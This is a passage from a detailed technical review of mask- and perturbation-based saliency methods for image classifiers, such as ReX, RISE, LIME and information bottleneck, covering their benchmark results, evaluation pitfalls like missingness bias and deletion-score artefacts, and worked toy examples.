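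The paper then appears to contradict itself by saying that its explanations overlap the covered areas more than RISE's do. This is probably an editing error, because the corresponding sentence in the first version, *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, compared RISE with the authors' earlier fault-localisation method.

A second test used COCO photographs of objects partly hidden by other things, and a network designed to handle occlusion. The photographs had no markings of the correct evidence, so Chockler and colleagues compared the sizes of the explanations. Their method's explanations averaged less than 13% of the image, compared with 37.8% for the fault-localisation method. When they kept only the top-ranked 20% of the pixels, the network still labelled 80% of the photographs correctly, an improvement of more than 20% over the older ranking.

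Occlusion Explanation had less of an advantage on unobstructed objects. It came a close third when the researchers pasted a panda into ImageNet photographs and measured how well each explanation matched the panda.

They also tried fill colours from black to white and found that the choice changed the average overlap with the covered areas by less than 4%. This suggests that the photobombing result does not depend on one particular colour. But all of these fills were plain colours, and Trędowicz and colleagues found a large difference between plain grey and blur for their own masks.

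### ReX against RISE, LIME and Grad-CAM

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on three networks and four collections of images. They passed every method's map through step 8 of their procedure, so that each produced a set of pixels that restored the label. They also divided the insertion scores by the network's confidence in the original photograph, so a score can exceed 1 if part of a photograph gives higher confidence than the whole.

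The table shows results for ResNet50. VOC2012 and ECSSD are image collections in which people have outlined the objects, and the last three columns give the share of the explanation that lies in the right area.

| Method | Size (ImageNet) | Insertion (ImageNet) | On the object (VOC2012) | On the object (ECSSD) | Outside the patch (photobombed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 64% | 62% | 97% |
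| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 32% | 67% | 85% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 30% | 65% | 89% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 29% | 55% | 88% |

ReX gave the smallest explanations for all three networks. Their average size ranged from 3.0% to 4.3% of the image for ResNet50 and from 2.9% to 3.6% for ConvNext. For a vision transformer, the range was 14% to 22%, compared with 28% to 40% for RISE. The paper reports an average size of 3% to 5%, which describes only ResNet50 and ConvNext.

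The size comparison favours ReX because it searches for small regions that keep the label, whereas RISE's maps are not meant to produce the smallest sufficient set. The washbasin example also shows that a small region can keep the label without high confidence.

The insertion scores are better evidence, because they measure how quickly confidence rises as pixels are added in ranked order. ReX had the highest insertion scores for ResNet50 on all four collections, but LIME scored higher than ReX on all four for the vision transformer. Gradient-based methods had better deletion scores than ReX, though Chockler and colleagues argue that a low deletion score does not indicate a good explanation.

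ReX's clearest advantage is on the photobombed images. The other methods' high figures are weak evidence of accuracy because most of each image lies outside the patch. KernelSHAP, another method in the comparison, needed 66% of the image to restore the label, and 92% of that lay outside the patch. A random choice of pixels would probably score about the same. By that standard, RISE, LIME and Grad-CAM did slightly worse than chance, perhaps because the patches lay on or near the objects and the methods' maps were too coarse to exclude the patches.

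The results on outlined objects are harder to interpret. On VOC2012, ReX's explanations lay on the object about twice as often as those of the other methods, but both LIME and Grad-CAM did better than ReX on ECSSD. The paper does not explain why the results differ so much between the two datasets.

ReX took about 4 seconds to produce a map, the same as LIME, while RISE took about 10. Finding the final set of pixels brought ReX's total to about 6 seconds. Grad-CAM produced maps almost instantly, but its total was about 4 seconds because its rankings needed more pixels to restore the label.

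### Hierarchical Perturbation

*Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) uses a similar plan but doesn't test combinations. Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe) divides the image into overlapping blocks and hides them one at a time, filling each with its own average colour. If the class score falls, HiPe adds the drop to the map at that block's position. It then repeats the process with smaller blocks, but only in regions whose values are at or above the midpoint between the map's lowest and highest values.

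For a 224×224 image, the first round needs only 49 blocks. On COCO, HiPe took less than a second per image, compared with about 26 seconds for RISE and 53 for Extremal Perturbations. Its pointing accuracy was 54.6%, about one percentage point below both. Its insertion score was better than RISE's (0.68 against 0.65), but its deletion score was worse (0.43 against 0.40).

In exchange for this speed, HiPe misses joint effects. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect when hiding two separate regions together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of hiding each alone. In the photograph of two dogs, HiPe would miss both dogs, as the sliding square does. The halfway threshold can also discard weaker evidence when one region has a much larger effect than the rest.

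Cooper and colleagues also tried smooth masks like those in RISE and found that they made HiPe slightly worse. Smooth edges probably matter less here because HiPe, unlike the gradient searches, does not adjust the shape of its blocks to change the score.

### Several explanations for one label

ReX normally returns one explanation, but its responsibility map can have several peaks. MultEX, the method in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, searches the same map for separate explanations. It places a circular window at random and gives the classifier only the pixels inside. If the classifier does not return the original label, MultEX enlarges the window. If that does not restore the label, it moves the window towards an area of higher average responsibility. Once a window restores the label, MultEX trims the contents using ReX's ranking. Finally, it selects as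 many explanations as it can without exceeding a chosen limit on overlap.

MultEX found at least two non-overlapping explanations for 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs on ResNet50. When each explanation had to reach at least 90% of the network's original confidence, the share fell to 48%. Many of the additional regions were therefore enough to make the label the network's top prediction, but with less than 90% of its original confidence. The average explanation covered about 8% of the image, and the search took about 15 seconds.

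The extra explanations can be useful. For example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and two of the explanations included part of the racket. A third lay on the player's shorts and had slightly higher confidence (0.25 compared with about 0.23). A method that returned only one of the first two would not have shown that the network could also get the label from the shorts.

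## Independent tests of the methods, and what the tests assume

Most results for Meaningful Perturbation, RISE, Ablation Paths and Occlusion Explanation come from the methods' own designers. Other researchers have compared attribution methods on newer networks, but of these four they have mostly tested only RISE.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven vision transformers or hybrids. Only three of the methods, RISE, LIME and the sliding square, worked by hiding regions of the image. They did not test Meaningful Perturbation, Ablation Paths or Occlusion Explanation.

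The table shows accuracy in the pointing game, with a box around each object as the target. A random point scored 0.61.

| Network | RISE | LIME | Sliding square | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Swin-B | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
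| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

RISE scored lowest of the three region-hiding methods on five of the eight networks, which may be because it used too few masks. It took 0.67 seconds per photograph, compared with about 10 seconds in the ReX experiments, and hardware seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The scores may also be noisier than a sample of 1,000 photographs would suggest. All 33 pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, such as 0.68 or 0.90. This pattern would be extremely unlikely with 1,000 photographs but guaranteed with 50. With 50 photographs, chance would typically move a score of 0.68 by about 0.07, so RISE's result on PVT-v2 would be hard to distinguish from that of a random point.

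RISE did best on stability, which measures how little a map changes when the photograph changes slightly, with an average rank of 2.5 among 11 methods. But its maps were by far the most even, scoring 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0 means every pixel has the same value. A nearly even map has little room to change, so RISE's stability may partly reflect the background level it adds to every pixel.

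The benchmark's main faithfulness test could not separate the methods. It hides 20 random sets of 224 pixels and correlates the change in the network's output with the total saliency of the hidden pixels. Average correlations ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09. Results for single photographs varied by 0.22 to 0.25, close to the 0.23 expected from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers. This is expected for a smooth map, because 224 scattered pixels are less than half a per cent of the image and almost any such sample has about the same total saliency.

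A method's rank on one network only weakly predicted its rank on another. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot assume results from ResNet apply to newer networks.

### RISE against greedy search

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) compares RISE with methods that search for the best order in which to reveal an image. These methods divide each photograph into 64 superpixels. A greedy search reveals one superpixel at a time, choosing whichever raises the class score most. The paper's own method, TRACE, first looks for a good set of eight superpixels by sampling random sets, keeping the highest-scoring ones and drawing more sets like them. A greedy search then orders the remaining superpixels.

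The table gives results for correctly classified ImageNet photographs on two networks, ResNet-101 and CLIP RN101. The second network learned to match pictures with captions. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. IGOS++ is the method in the comparison most similar to Meaningful Perturbation, because both adjust a mask by gradient descent.

| Method | ResNet-101 insertion | ResNet-101 deletion | CLIP insertion | CLIP deletion |
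|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.685 | 0.072 |
| Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.668 | 0.046 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.450 | 0.111 |
| IGOS++ | 0.484 | 0.356 | 0.259 | 0.193 |
| Gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 | 0.339 | 0.210 |

RISE clearly beat IGOS++, and greedy search clearly beat RISE. Meaningful Perturbation, Ablation Paths and Occlusion Explanation were again absent.

Greedy search has an advantage here because it chooses each superpixel by nearly the same quantity that the insertion score measures. Its lead shows that it raises that score well, which is not quite the same as finding what the network relied on. Other experiments in the paper show that the score is only loosely tied to particular regions. On 100 photographs and a third network, CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search scored 0.839, and it still scored about 0.826 when it started from a randomly chosen set of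 superpixels.

Gu and colleagues also compared TRACE's best set of four superpixels with the top four from its best set of six. On average, the two sets shared 43% of their superpixels, yet the insertion scores were 0.868 and 0.870. Two maps can therefore score almost equally while highlighting mostly different places.

TRACE can also correct wrong answers. When two models that answer questions about pictures were shown only the regions TRACE selected, one corrected 94.4% of 270 wrong answers and the other corrected 96.0% of 300. This could be useful in practice, but it is weaker as an explanation, because the search looked for regions that produced the right answer, and the model had given a different one when it saw the whole picture.

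### When a deletion test rewards artefacts

Deletion and insertion tests use their own masks, which need not be simple. If a map's top-ranked pixels form a fine pattern, the deletion test applies that pattern to the photograph, and the network may fail because of the pattern rather than because evidence is missing.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* tests 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs. One of its tests arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2×2 grid and measures what share of the top-ranked pixels falls in the correct quarter. This test counts only pixels whose high ranking provably survives small changes to the image.

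On ResNet-18, maps made from gradients at the network's last layer did no better than chance on the grid test, yet deleting their top-ranked pixels sharply reduced the network's confidence. The paper attributes the drop to grid-like patterns in the maps, since deleting pixels in this arrangement disrupts the prediction even though the patterns don't locate the evidence.

RISE was the only one of the four methods included, and it did well on both tests. Its localisation was nearly perfect when only the top 10% of pixels counted, and the paper ranks it as one of the two best methods overall. These results are more favourable to RISE than those of the August 2026 benchmark. The grid test is the fairer measure of location because a method gains nothing by pointing at the centre.

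Wang and Wang (2024), cited in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026), showed that this weakness can also be exploited deliberately, by using an optimiser to choose the order of removal that most changes the prediction. The resulting order scores well without being a good account of the model's behaviour.

### Does a low deletion score describe the explanation?

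In their 2026 paper on ReX, Chockler and colleagues argue that a low deletion score reflects the model and the type of image more than the quality of the explanation. Their example is a photograph of a starfish with four separate regions, each sufficient for the label. ReX's map gets an excellent insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32, because the label doesn't change until the test has damaged all four regions. The deletion score for an image of a bison with only one such region is 0.1.

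The argument is right about comparisons between photographs. If the evidence is repeated four times, more of the image has to be deleted, even with a perfect ranking. But the score could still reflect the quality of the ranking, and the paper's own results allow a test. The table gives deletion scores on the same ImageNet photographs, divided by the network's original confidence.

| Method | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNext |
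|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| ReX | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| RISE | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The ranking strongly affects the score. On ResNet50, the scores differ by a factor of four, whereas they would be nearly constant if they depended only on the model and the image. The model matters too, since RISE's score is three times as high on ConvNext as on the transformer.

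KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion scores on these photographs are almost identical for all three networks, for example 0.25 and 0.26 on ResNet50. A random ranking would produce this result, because both tests would show the network random subsets of the pixels. If KernelSHAP's ranking is close to random, then on ResNet50 a random ranking beats LIME, ReX, RISE and Grad-CAM at deletion, even though all four do far better than it at insertion.

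This is probably because scattered holes damage the prediction more than compact ones do. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same effect, in which removing pixels at random can change a classification more than removing them in an orderly way, because the pattern of holes itself adds information.

This also changes what the starfish example shows. Chockler and colleagues say that to get a low deletion score, a map has to rank one sufficient region first and the rest almost at random. Suppose that each of the four regions covers 5% of the photograph. A map that ranks all four first destroys the evidence after at most 20% of the pixels are deleted, so it scores about 0.20 or lower. If a region stops being sufficient when half its pixels are gone, a map that ranks one region first and the remaining pixels at random scores about 0.53, which is much worse. The second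 map scores better only if the network fails after losing far fewer scattered pixels. For example, if the network fails after losing 10% of the remaining pixels, the score is about 0.15.

The random part of the map therefore helps only when the network is sensitive to scattered holes. On the vision transformer, KernelSHAP has the worst deletion score in the table and the compact maps do better, as expected if that network is less sensitive to such holes. Deletion scores can still compare two rankings on the same photograph and network if both produce similarly compact masks, but comparing a speckled map with a smooth one mostly measures how the network reacts to speckle.

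### How far a guess at the centre gets

The pointing game avoids the problem of running the network on masked images. But always guessing the centre of the image scores about 70% on VOC07, so a method can get much of a score in the eighties without using any information about the network.

The August 2026 benchmark makes the pointing game easier still by counting the whole box around an object as the target. These boxes cover 59% of the photograph on average. A box that covers more than half of a photograph must span more than half its width and more than half its height, so it always contains the centre. Always guessing the centre should therefore score clearly higher than the random point's 0.61, and it may well beat RISE's 0.68 on Swin-B and PVT-v2.

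The game also favours smooth maps because only the highest pixel counts. One stray pixel can decide the result in a speckled map, whereas smoothing moves the peak towards the middle of a broad bright area. For example, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient map over several noisy copies of the photograph, raised the plain gradient's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.85 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.62 to 0.92 on PVT-v2.

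Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map's total saliency that lay inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM had perfect pointing scores on three networks, but only 51% to 60% of its saliency was on the object. A map with evenly spread saliency would have scored 18%. They ran this stricter measure only on gradient-based methods and the Grad-CAM family, so RISE has no score.

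### Crossword puzzles and missing patches

Mask methods assume that a network shown part of a photograph makes a sensible guess from what remains. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested this assumption and found that it often fails. They use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by how an image is masked rather than by the loss of the hidden content.

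They removed 16×16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they deleted the tokens that represent the patches inside the network, so the model processes only the remaining patches, with no fill in place of the missing ones.

In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle" after random patches were blacked out. With half the patches missing, its predictions across many photographs were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes.

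ResNet-50 also changed its label quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new labels were mostly unrelated to the original. The transformer kept its original label longer, and its mistakes were usually related to the subject. Jain and colleagues repeated the tests with other architectures, fills, patch sizes and datasets, and with superpixels instead of square patches, and reported similar conclusions.

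The main comparison changes both the network and the masking method, so it doesn't show that transformers are immune. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) has the same limitation. In its example photographs, ResNet-50 makes errors after masking while transformers still classify the images correctly, but the transformers again discard the masked tokens.

The KernelSHAP results allow a rough comparison of three models, all tested with filled pixels. When pixels were removed nearly at random, ResNet50 kept about 26% of its original confidence on average, the vision transformer 35%, and ConvNext 41%. ConvNext is a convolutional network, so tolerance of removed pixels probably depends on training as well as architecture.

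The fill affects explanations directly. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. The patches agreed little more than random choices would. This is compatible with the 2021 report by Chockler and colleagues that fill colour had little effect on Occlusion Explanation, because they measured average overlap with a covered area, which can stay the same while individual maps change.

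In another test, removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed ResNet-50's label about as quickly as removing random patches. On the transformer, LIME's ranking was clearly better than random. A poor result for a mask method on a convolutional network may therefore come from a flaw in the test, the explanation or both.

The four methods are exposed to this bias to different degrees. Meaningful Perturbation usually blurs a small region and leaves the rest intact. RISE dims about half of every photograph, although its soft edges look less like a crossword than hard black squares do. Ablation Paths and Occlusion Explanation both depend on images that are almost entirely hidden. The 25% figure for black patches is a good reason to check what a network predicts on the masked images, though it isn't necessarily a limit for all four methods.

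Deleting tokens would avoid the fill but limit the masks each method could use. A token is either present or absent, so Meaningful Perturbation and Ablation Paths could not use partly hidden pixels. RISE would need hard-edged cells that line up with the patches, and Occlusion Explanation could not divide a region into pieces smaller than a patch.

### Adapting the network to the masks

Training on masked images can also reduce the bias. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing, its predicted labels changed much less often under masking. Retraining made little difference to the transformer. As with Formby and colleagues' classifier, though, the maps then explain the retrained network rather than the original.

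Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) propose a much smaller change in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They found that blacking out patches of brain scans shifted a tumour-detecting vision transformer's predictions towards "healthy", even when they left the central patches, which were most likely to contain the tumour, visible. A transformer can therefore show the same bias when the fill is black.

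Their correction leaves the network alone and adjusts its raw class scores, z:

corrected scores = W × z + b

The program fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked scan matches the prediction for the whole scan. The correction made LIME and SHAP explanations more accurate on the brain scans by the paper's measure, which tests whether the top-ranked features can maintain the original confidence. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each fraction of patches hidden, because the bias changes with that fraction.

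The approach suggests that much of the bias is a simple shift between classes. But the training target remains "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour, so the correction partly learns to give an answer that the visible evidence doesn't support. The paper's measure of bias would not reveal this because it compares only how often each class appears before and after masking. The correction is also harder to fit for ImageNet, where 1,000 classes would require about a million numbers. The paper suggests a simpler W for such cases.

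Scoring explanations by retraining has its own problems. The standard procedure, ROAR, removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image and trains a new network on what is left. If the explanation is good, the new network should do badly. Cai and colleagues found that three gradient methods scored worse than random on this test. They trace the problem to pixels with negative attribution values, which count against the label but often lie on the object. These pixels rank last, so they stay in the image and show the new network where the object is.

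They recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels instead and retraining only the network's last layer, which leaves most of the original network unchanged. In most of their tests, this ranked the methods in the order theory predicts. The exception was a transformer, Swin-T, on which Integrated Gradients did little better than a random ranking and much worse than SmoothGrad, which theory ranks lower. However, they tested only gradient methods, and keeping the top pixels still lets the outline of the mask reveal the class.

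### Maps of a network with random weights

A more basic test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, make the map again and compare the two maps. If they look alike, the map depends mostly on the photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), cited by Gu and colleagues, found that some convincing maps depend surprisingly little on the network's weights or training data.

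Neither of the summer 2026 comparisons includes this check, so we can only predict the four methods' results from their algorithms. All four should pass in the basic sense that their maps depend on the network's output. With random weights, each of 1,000 classes might get a probability near 0.001 whatever the mask hides. Meaningful Perturbation's penalties would then outweigh any possible drop in the score, and the search should return a mask that hides almost nothing. For Occlusion Explanation, the label might stay the same with every pixel hidden, in which case no region would have any responsibility.

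RISE and Ablation Paths could produce more misleading pictures. If the score never changes, a RISE map shows only sampling noise, and reusing the same masks would produce the same blotches for every photograph. Ablation Paths always ranks the whole image, and if the network provides little guidance, the smoothing filter would largely determine the shape.

Passing this check would still be little evidence that a mask is free of artefacts. Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets transferred poorly between two copies of ResNet18, which suggests that a mask that fools a network through fine detail depends very closely on that network's weights. Such a mask would pass easily because it would change completely when the weights changed.

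## The same model behaviour seen through each method

A classifier written by hand gives a direct test of a saliency map, because its rule is in plain view.

This example uses an image made of four equal cells, A to D, and a classifier that gives a class a score of 1 or 0. Under the *single* rule, the score is 1 whenever A is visible. Under the *both* rule, A and B must both be visible, like the wheel and handlebars in the bicycle example. Under the *either* rule, A or B is enough, as in the photograph of two dogs. C and D never affect the score.

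If each method hides only whole cells, there are 16 possible masked images, and their scores define the rule completely. Every method then uses the same scores, so any differences between their results must come from how they summarise those scores.

### Four cells and three rules

| | Single: A | Both: A and B | Either: A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion game hides | A | one of the pair | A and B |
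| Preservation game keeps | A | A and B | one of the pair |
| RISE, needed cell / idle cell | 1 / ½ | ½ / ¼ | 1 / ¾ |
| Best retaining score of an ablation path | ¾ | ½ | ¾ |
| Responsibility of each needed cell (2021 definition) | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The first two rows follow from the rules. The RISE values for the "single" and "both" rules come from the earlier calculation for k needed cells, with k = 1 and k = 2. Under the "either" rule, every mask that shows A scores 1, while a mask that shows C scores 0 only if it hides both A and B, so C gets ¾.

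Suppose the ablation path replaces one cell at a time, and a cell stops counting as soon as its replacement begins. Under the single rule, the best path replaces A last and keeps the score at 1 for three-quarters of its length. Under the both rule, it can replace only C and D before the score falls, so the score stays at 1 for half the path. Under the either rule, it can also replace A or B early, so the score again stays at 1 for three-quarters of the path.

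Hiding A alone removes the label under the single rule and the both rule, so A's responsibility is 1. Under the either rule, B has to be hidden first, which lowers A's responsibility to ½. Hiding C or D never affects the label, whichever other cells are hidden, so their responsibility is 0.

### Which rules look alike

Each summary fails to distinguish two of the three rules. The deletion game hides one cell under the "single" and "both" rules, so its mask does not show that B was also necessary under the "both" rule. The preservation game and the retaining path keep one cell under the "single" and "either" rules, so under the "either" rule B may rank as the least important cell in the image even though it would have been enough alone.

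RISE finds A and B under the both and either rules, but it cannot show how they combine. A and B score ¼ higher than the idle cells under each rule, so the two maps are identical once their values are stretched over a colour scale. A classifier that adds half a point for each visible cell of the pair gives ¾ for A and B and ½ for the idle cells, which produces the same map. Responsibility has the same problem after rescaling, since each rule produces two equally bright cells on a black background.

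RISE's raw values do contain the missing information. Dividing the needed value by the idle value gives 2 for the both rule, 1½ for the adding rule and 1⅓ for the either rule. These ratios don't depend on how confident the classifier is, but they hold only if the fill alone gives the class a score of zero. A simpler way to tell the both rule from the either rule is to run the classifier once more with A hidden, because the label disappears under the both rule and survives under the either rule.

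Two outputs together can also distinguish the rules. Running both the deletion and preservation games gives a different pair of mask sizes for each rule. Occlusion Explanation returns both a responsibility map and a final set of pixels. If the map has two peaks and the final set contains only one of them, that peak was enough for the classification.

RISE's bright idle cells also affect some benchmarks. Under the single rule, A receives 1 out of a total of 2½, so only 40% of the saliency lies on the one cell that matters. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, arranged four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured the share of each map's saliency in the correct quarter. RISE scored 28%, barely above the 25% of an even map. On photographs of industrial defects, RISE's ranking of pixels was useful, scoring 0.923 for placing defective pixels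 above nearby ones, where chance is 0.5. The amounts of saliency were not useful, because only 2.1% of the total lay in the box around the defect, compared with 1.9% for a random map.

### What gradients add to the problem

Methods that search by gradient descent need a score for partly hidden cells. Let a and b be the fractions of A and B that are visible. A natural score is a × b for the "both" rule and a + b − a × b for the "either" rule. As a increases, the score rises at rate b under the "both" rule and 1 − b under the "either" rule.

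In the untouched photograph, b is 1, so the rate under the either rule is zero, and a deletion search that starts there gets no signal to hide either dog. The preservation search has the same difficulty with the both rule if it starts from a completely hidden image. The starting disc in Meaningful Perturbation saves time, but it also starts the search with the score already suppressed, so if the disc covers both dogs, the search can find that both need to stay hidden.

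Ablation Paths starts from a path that fades the whole image evenly. Along it, the score's average rate of change is ½ for dog A and ½ for dog B, whether the classifier needs both dogs or only one. Integrated Gradients uses this same straight path, so its maps are identical in the two cases. Ablation Paths then searches for a better path, but when one dog is enough, choosing between the dogs raises the retaining score only slightly. Fading them together after C and D gives about 0.83, while keeping one dog until last gives 0.875. A real search might stop at either result, so a path that shows both dogs does not prove that the classifier needs both.

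### Evidence scattered over the whole image

Now suppose the image contains 49 small marks, one in each cell of RISE's 7×7 grid, and the class score is the share of marks visible. Carter and colleagues' pixel subsets suggest that real networks can respond to cues this scattered.

RISE gives every cell about 0.51, because showing one more mark barely changes the average. A classifier that ignores the image and always returns 0.5 would produce almost the same flat map. With 8,000 masks, sampling noise would be about as large as the difference between the two maps.

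Meaningful Perturbation blurs the whole picture and returns an even heatmap, much as it would for twenty scattered marks. Fully hiding one marked cell of its 28×28 grid lowers the score by about 0.020 but adds 0.040 to the penalties, so the search does not pick out single marks.

Extremal Perturbations gives a more specific and more misleading result. A compact mask covering 10% of the image keeps about five marks wherever it lies, so its position depends on the starting point and small chance effects in the search. The mask still forms a neat patch that looks like the region the model relies on. Larger masks show that this is misleading, because the score keeps rising with mask size and even the 80% mask falls short of the original score.

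For Ablation Paths, every order of removal gives the same retaining score, ½, because each step removes the same share of the marks. The filter then largely determines the map, and may push the highlighted region into a corner. Plotting the score along the path would reveal the problem, because the score falls in a straight line.

Occlusion Explanation needs a label rather than a score, so suppose the label stays the same as long as at least 40% of the marks are visible. If the cuts are even, any two of the four rectangles are enough to keep it. Each rectangle then has a responsibility of ⅓, and the search stops at the first division because all four are equal. The final set covers roughly 40% of the picture, and nothing distinguishes its pixels from the rest.

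All four families of method can therefore fail here. An even map at least looks uninformative, but a compact patch from a fixed-area or path search is more likely to mislead because it resembles the result for a classifier that actually relies on one object.

### Evidence in a thin outline

An outline causes trouble for a different reason. Its evidence is connected, but much narrower than most masks can be. For example, a 2-pixel-wide line forming a circle 112 pixels across covers 1.4% of a 224×224 image.

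The soft discs in Extremal Perturbations keep a band about 46 pixels wide at half strength or more. A mask that follows the whole circle therefore covers about 32% of the image, and the line makes up less than a twentieth of the area the mask keeps. A mask covering 10% of the image can follow only about a third of the circle. Ablation Paths has a similar limit, because after one pass of a 7-pixel Gaussian filter, a band must be about 27 pixels wide for its centre to stay 95% visible.

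Meaningful Perturbation would probably fill in the circle. Leaving the middle unblurred lowers the size penalty by about 0.008, but the extra edge adds a penalty of about 0.025, even if it fades over four cells. A reader would see a solid disc and conclude that the object's surface mattered.

The circle crosses 16 of RISE's 49 cells when centred on the image. If the score rises steadily with the visible length of the outline, the map shows a broad ring. If the class needs the whole outline, only one mask in 65,536 shows all of it, so 8,000 masks would probably include none that do.

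Occlusion Explanation can do better, but only if a short piece of the line is enough for the label. It can then narrow the search to rectangles a few pixels wide containing that piece. If the label depends on the whole circle, the search stops once both cuts cross the circle, because every rectangle is then essential. Two random cuts would both miss a circle this size only a quarter of the time.

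### Counting the bits that get through

The information bottleneck of Schulz and colleagues defines simplicity by how much signal passes through the network, so it does not need the evidence to form a compact shape. It mixes each internal value with noise and minimises

classification loss + β × information let through

where the loss is small when the network gives the class a high probability. The constant β sets how heavily the information counts.

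For one internal value, let m be the share of signal kept and z the value's distance from its average, in standard deviations. The information term is

−ln(1 − m) + ½ × [(1 − m)² + m²z² − 1]

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. When m is 0, no information passes and the term is 0. Unusual signals take more bits to preserve. When m is ½, for example, 0.46 bits pass for an average value and 1.18 bits for a value two standard deviations from the mean.

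The total number of bits is a sum over locations, so passing twenty marks far apart takes as many bits as passing twenty similar marks side by side, which is an advantage when the evidence is scattered. Because bits are an absolute unit, they can also distinguish a flat map with a little information everywhere from one with none. However, the amount of information depends on β. When Schulz and colleagues set β too high, the bottleneck discarded everything and the class probability fell to 0.

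Shape still matters in practice because the method smooths its mask to avoid a grid pattern. In ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues placed the bottleneck where the network has reduced a 224×224 photograph to a 28×28 grid. Marks 32 pixels apart could stay separate, but a 2-pixel line would appear as a band at least 8 pixels wide. Each value in the grid also depends on a wider area of the photograph, which makes a mark's true position less certain.

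The either rule is still a problem, because once one dog's signal gets through, passing the other's adds bits without much improving the classification. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several objects of the class. Their guarantee that a zero-bit region is unnecessary still holds, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the region is irrelevant.

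Schulz and colleagues tested the bottleneck on 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which the object's box covered less than a third of the frame. For each photograph, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the box contained and measured the share that fell inside it. With ResNet-50, the bottleneck scored 0.620, compared with 0.468 for the next-best method tested and 0.341 for sliding occlusion. They did not test RISE or any method that searches for a mask on the pixels, so the result doesn't show that counting bits works better than the other restrictions. The bottleneck's maps also changed substantially when they randomised the network's final layer, as maps that depend on the network should.

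Placing the bottleneck nearer the input gives a finer map but can make the estimate of information less accurate. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) moved the bottleneck towards the input of VGG16 for a photograph of a broom. The estimate became less accurate, the values spread out, and the broom faded from the map. To fix this, they first find the useful signals in a deep layer, then look for an input mask that reproduces them, and use that mask to guide a second bottleneck on the pixels. This gives detail at full resolution, which should suit the outline. But if the deep layer's mask has dropped one of two dogs, the second stage will presumably drop it too.

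A single layer can also miss evidence that the network uses elsewhere. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and combines several layers. Hong and colleagues state that the activations their method discards are unnecessary in every layer it targets. This guarantee is broader but still concerns necessity, so it does not settle the either rule.

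*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) trains a vision transformer with the bottleneck built in, which limits the information that can pass between patches. The resulting counts describe a network trained under this limit, and can't be used to inspect one that was already trained without it.

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) instead removes the neurons that seem to matter least for one photograph, then takes the gradient of the remaining network. The method could remove about half the neurons without changing the output. It doesn't penalise scattered evidence, but it scores each neuron separately, so if either of two neurons is enough to produce the output, both can look dispensable. Occlusion with a sliding square has the same weakness with regions of the image.

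### Building the explanation from wavelets

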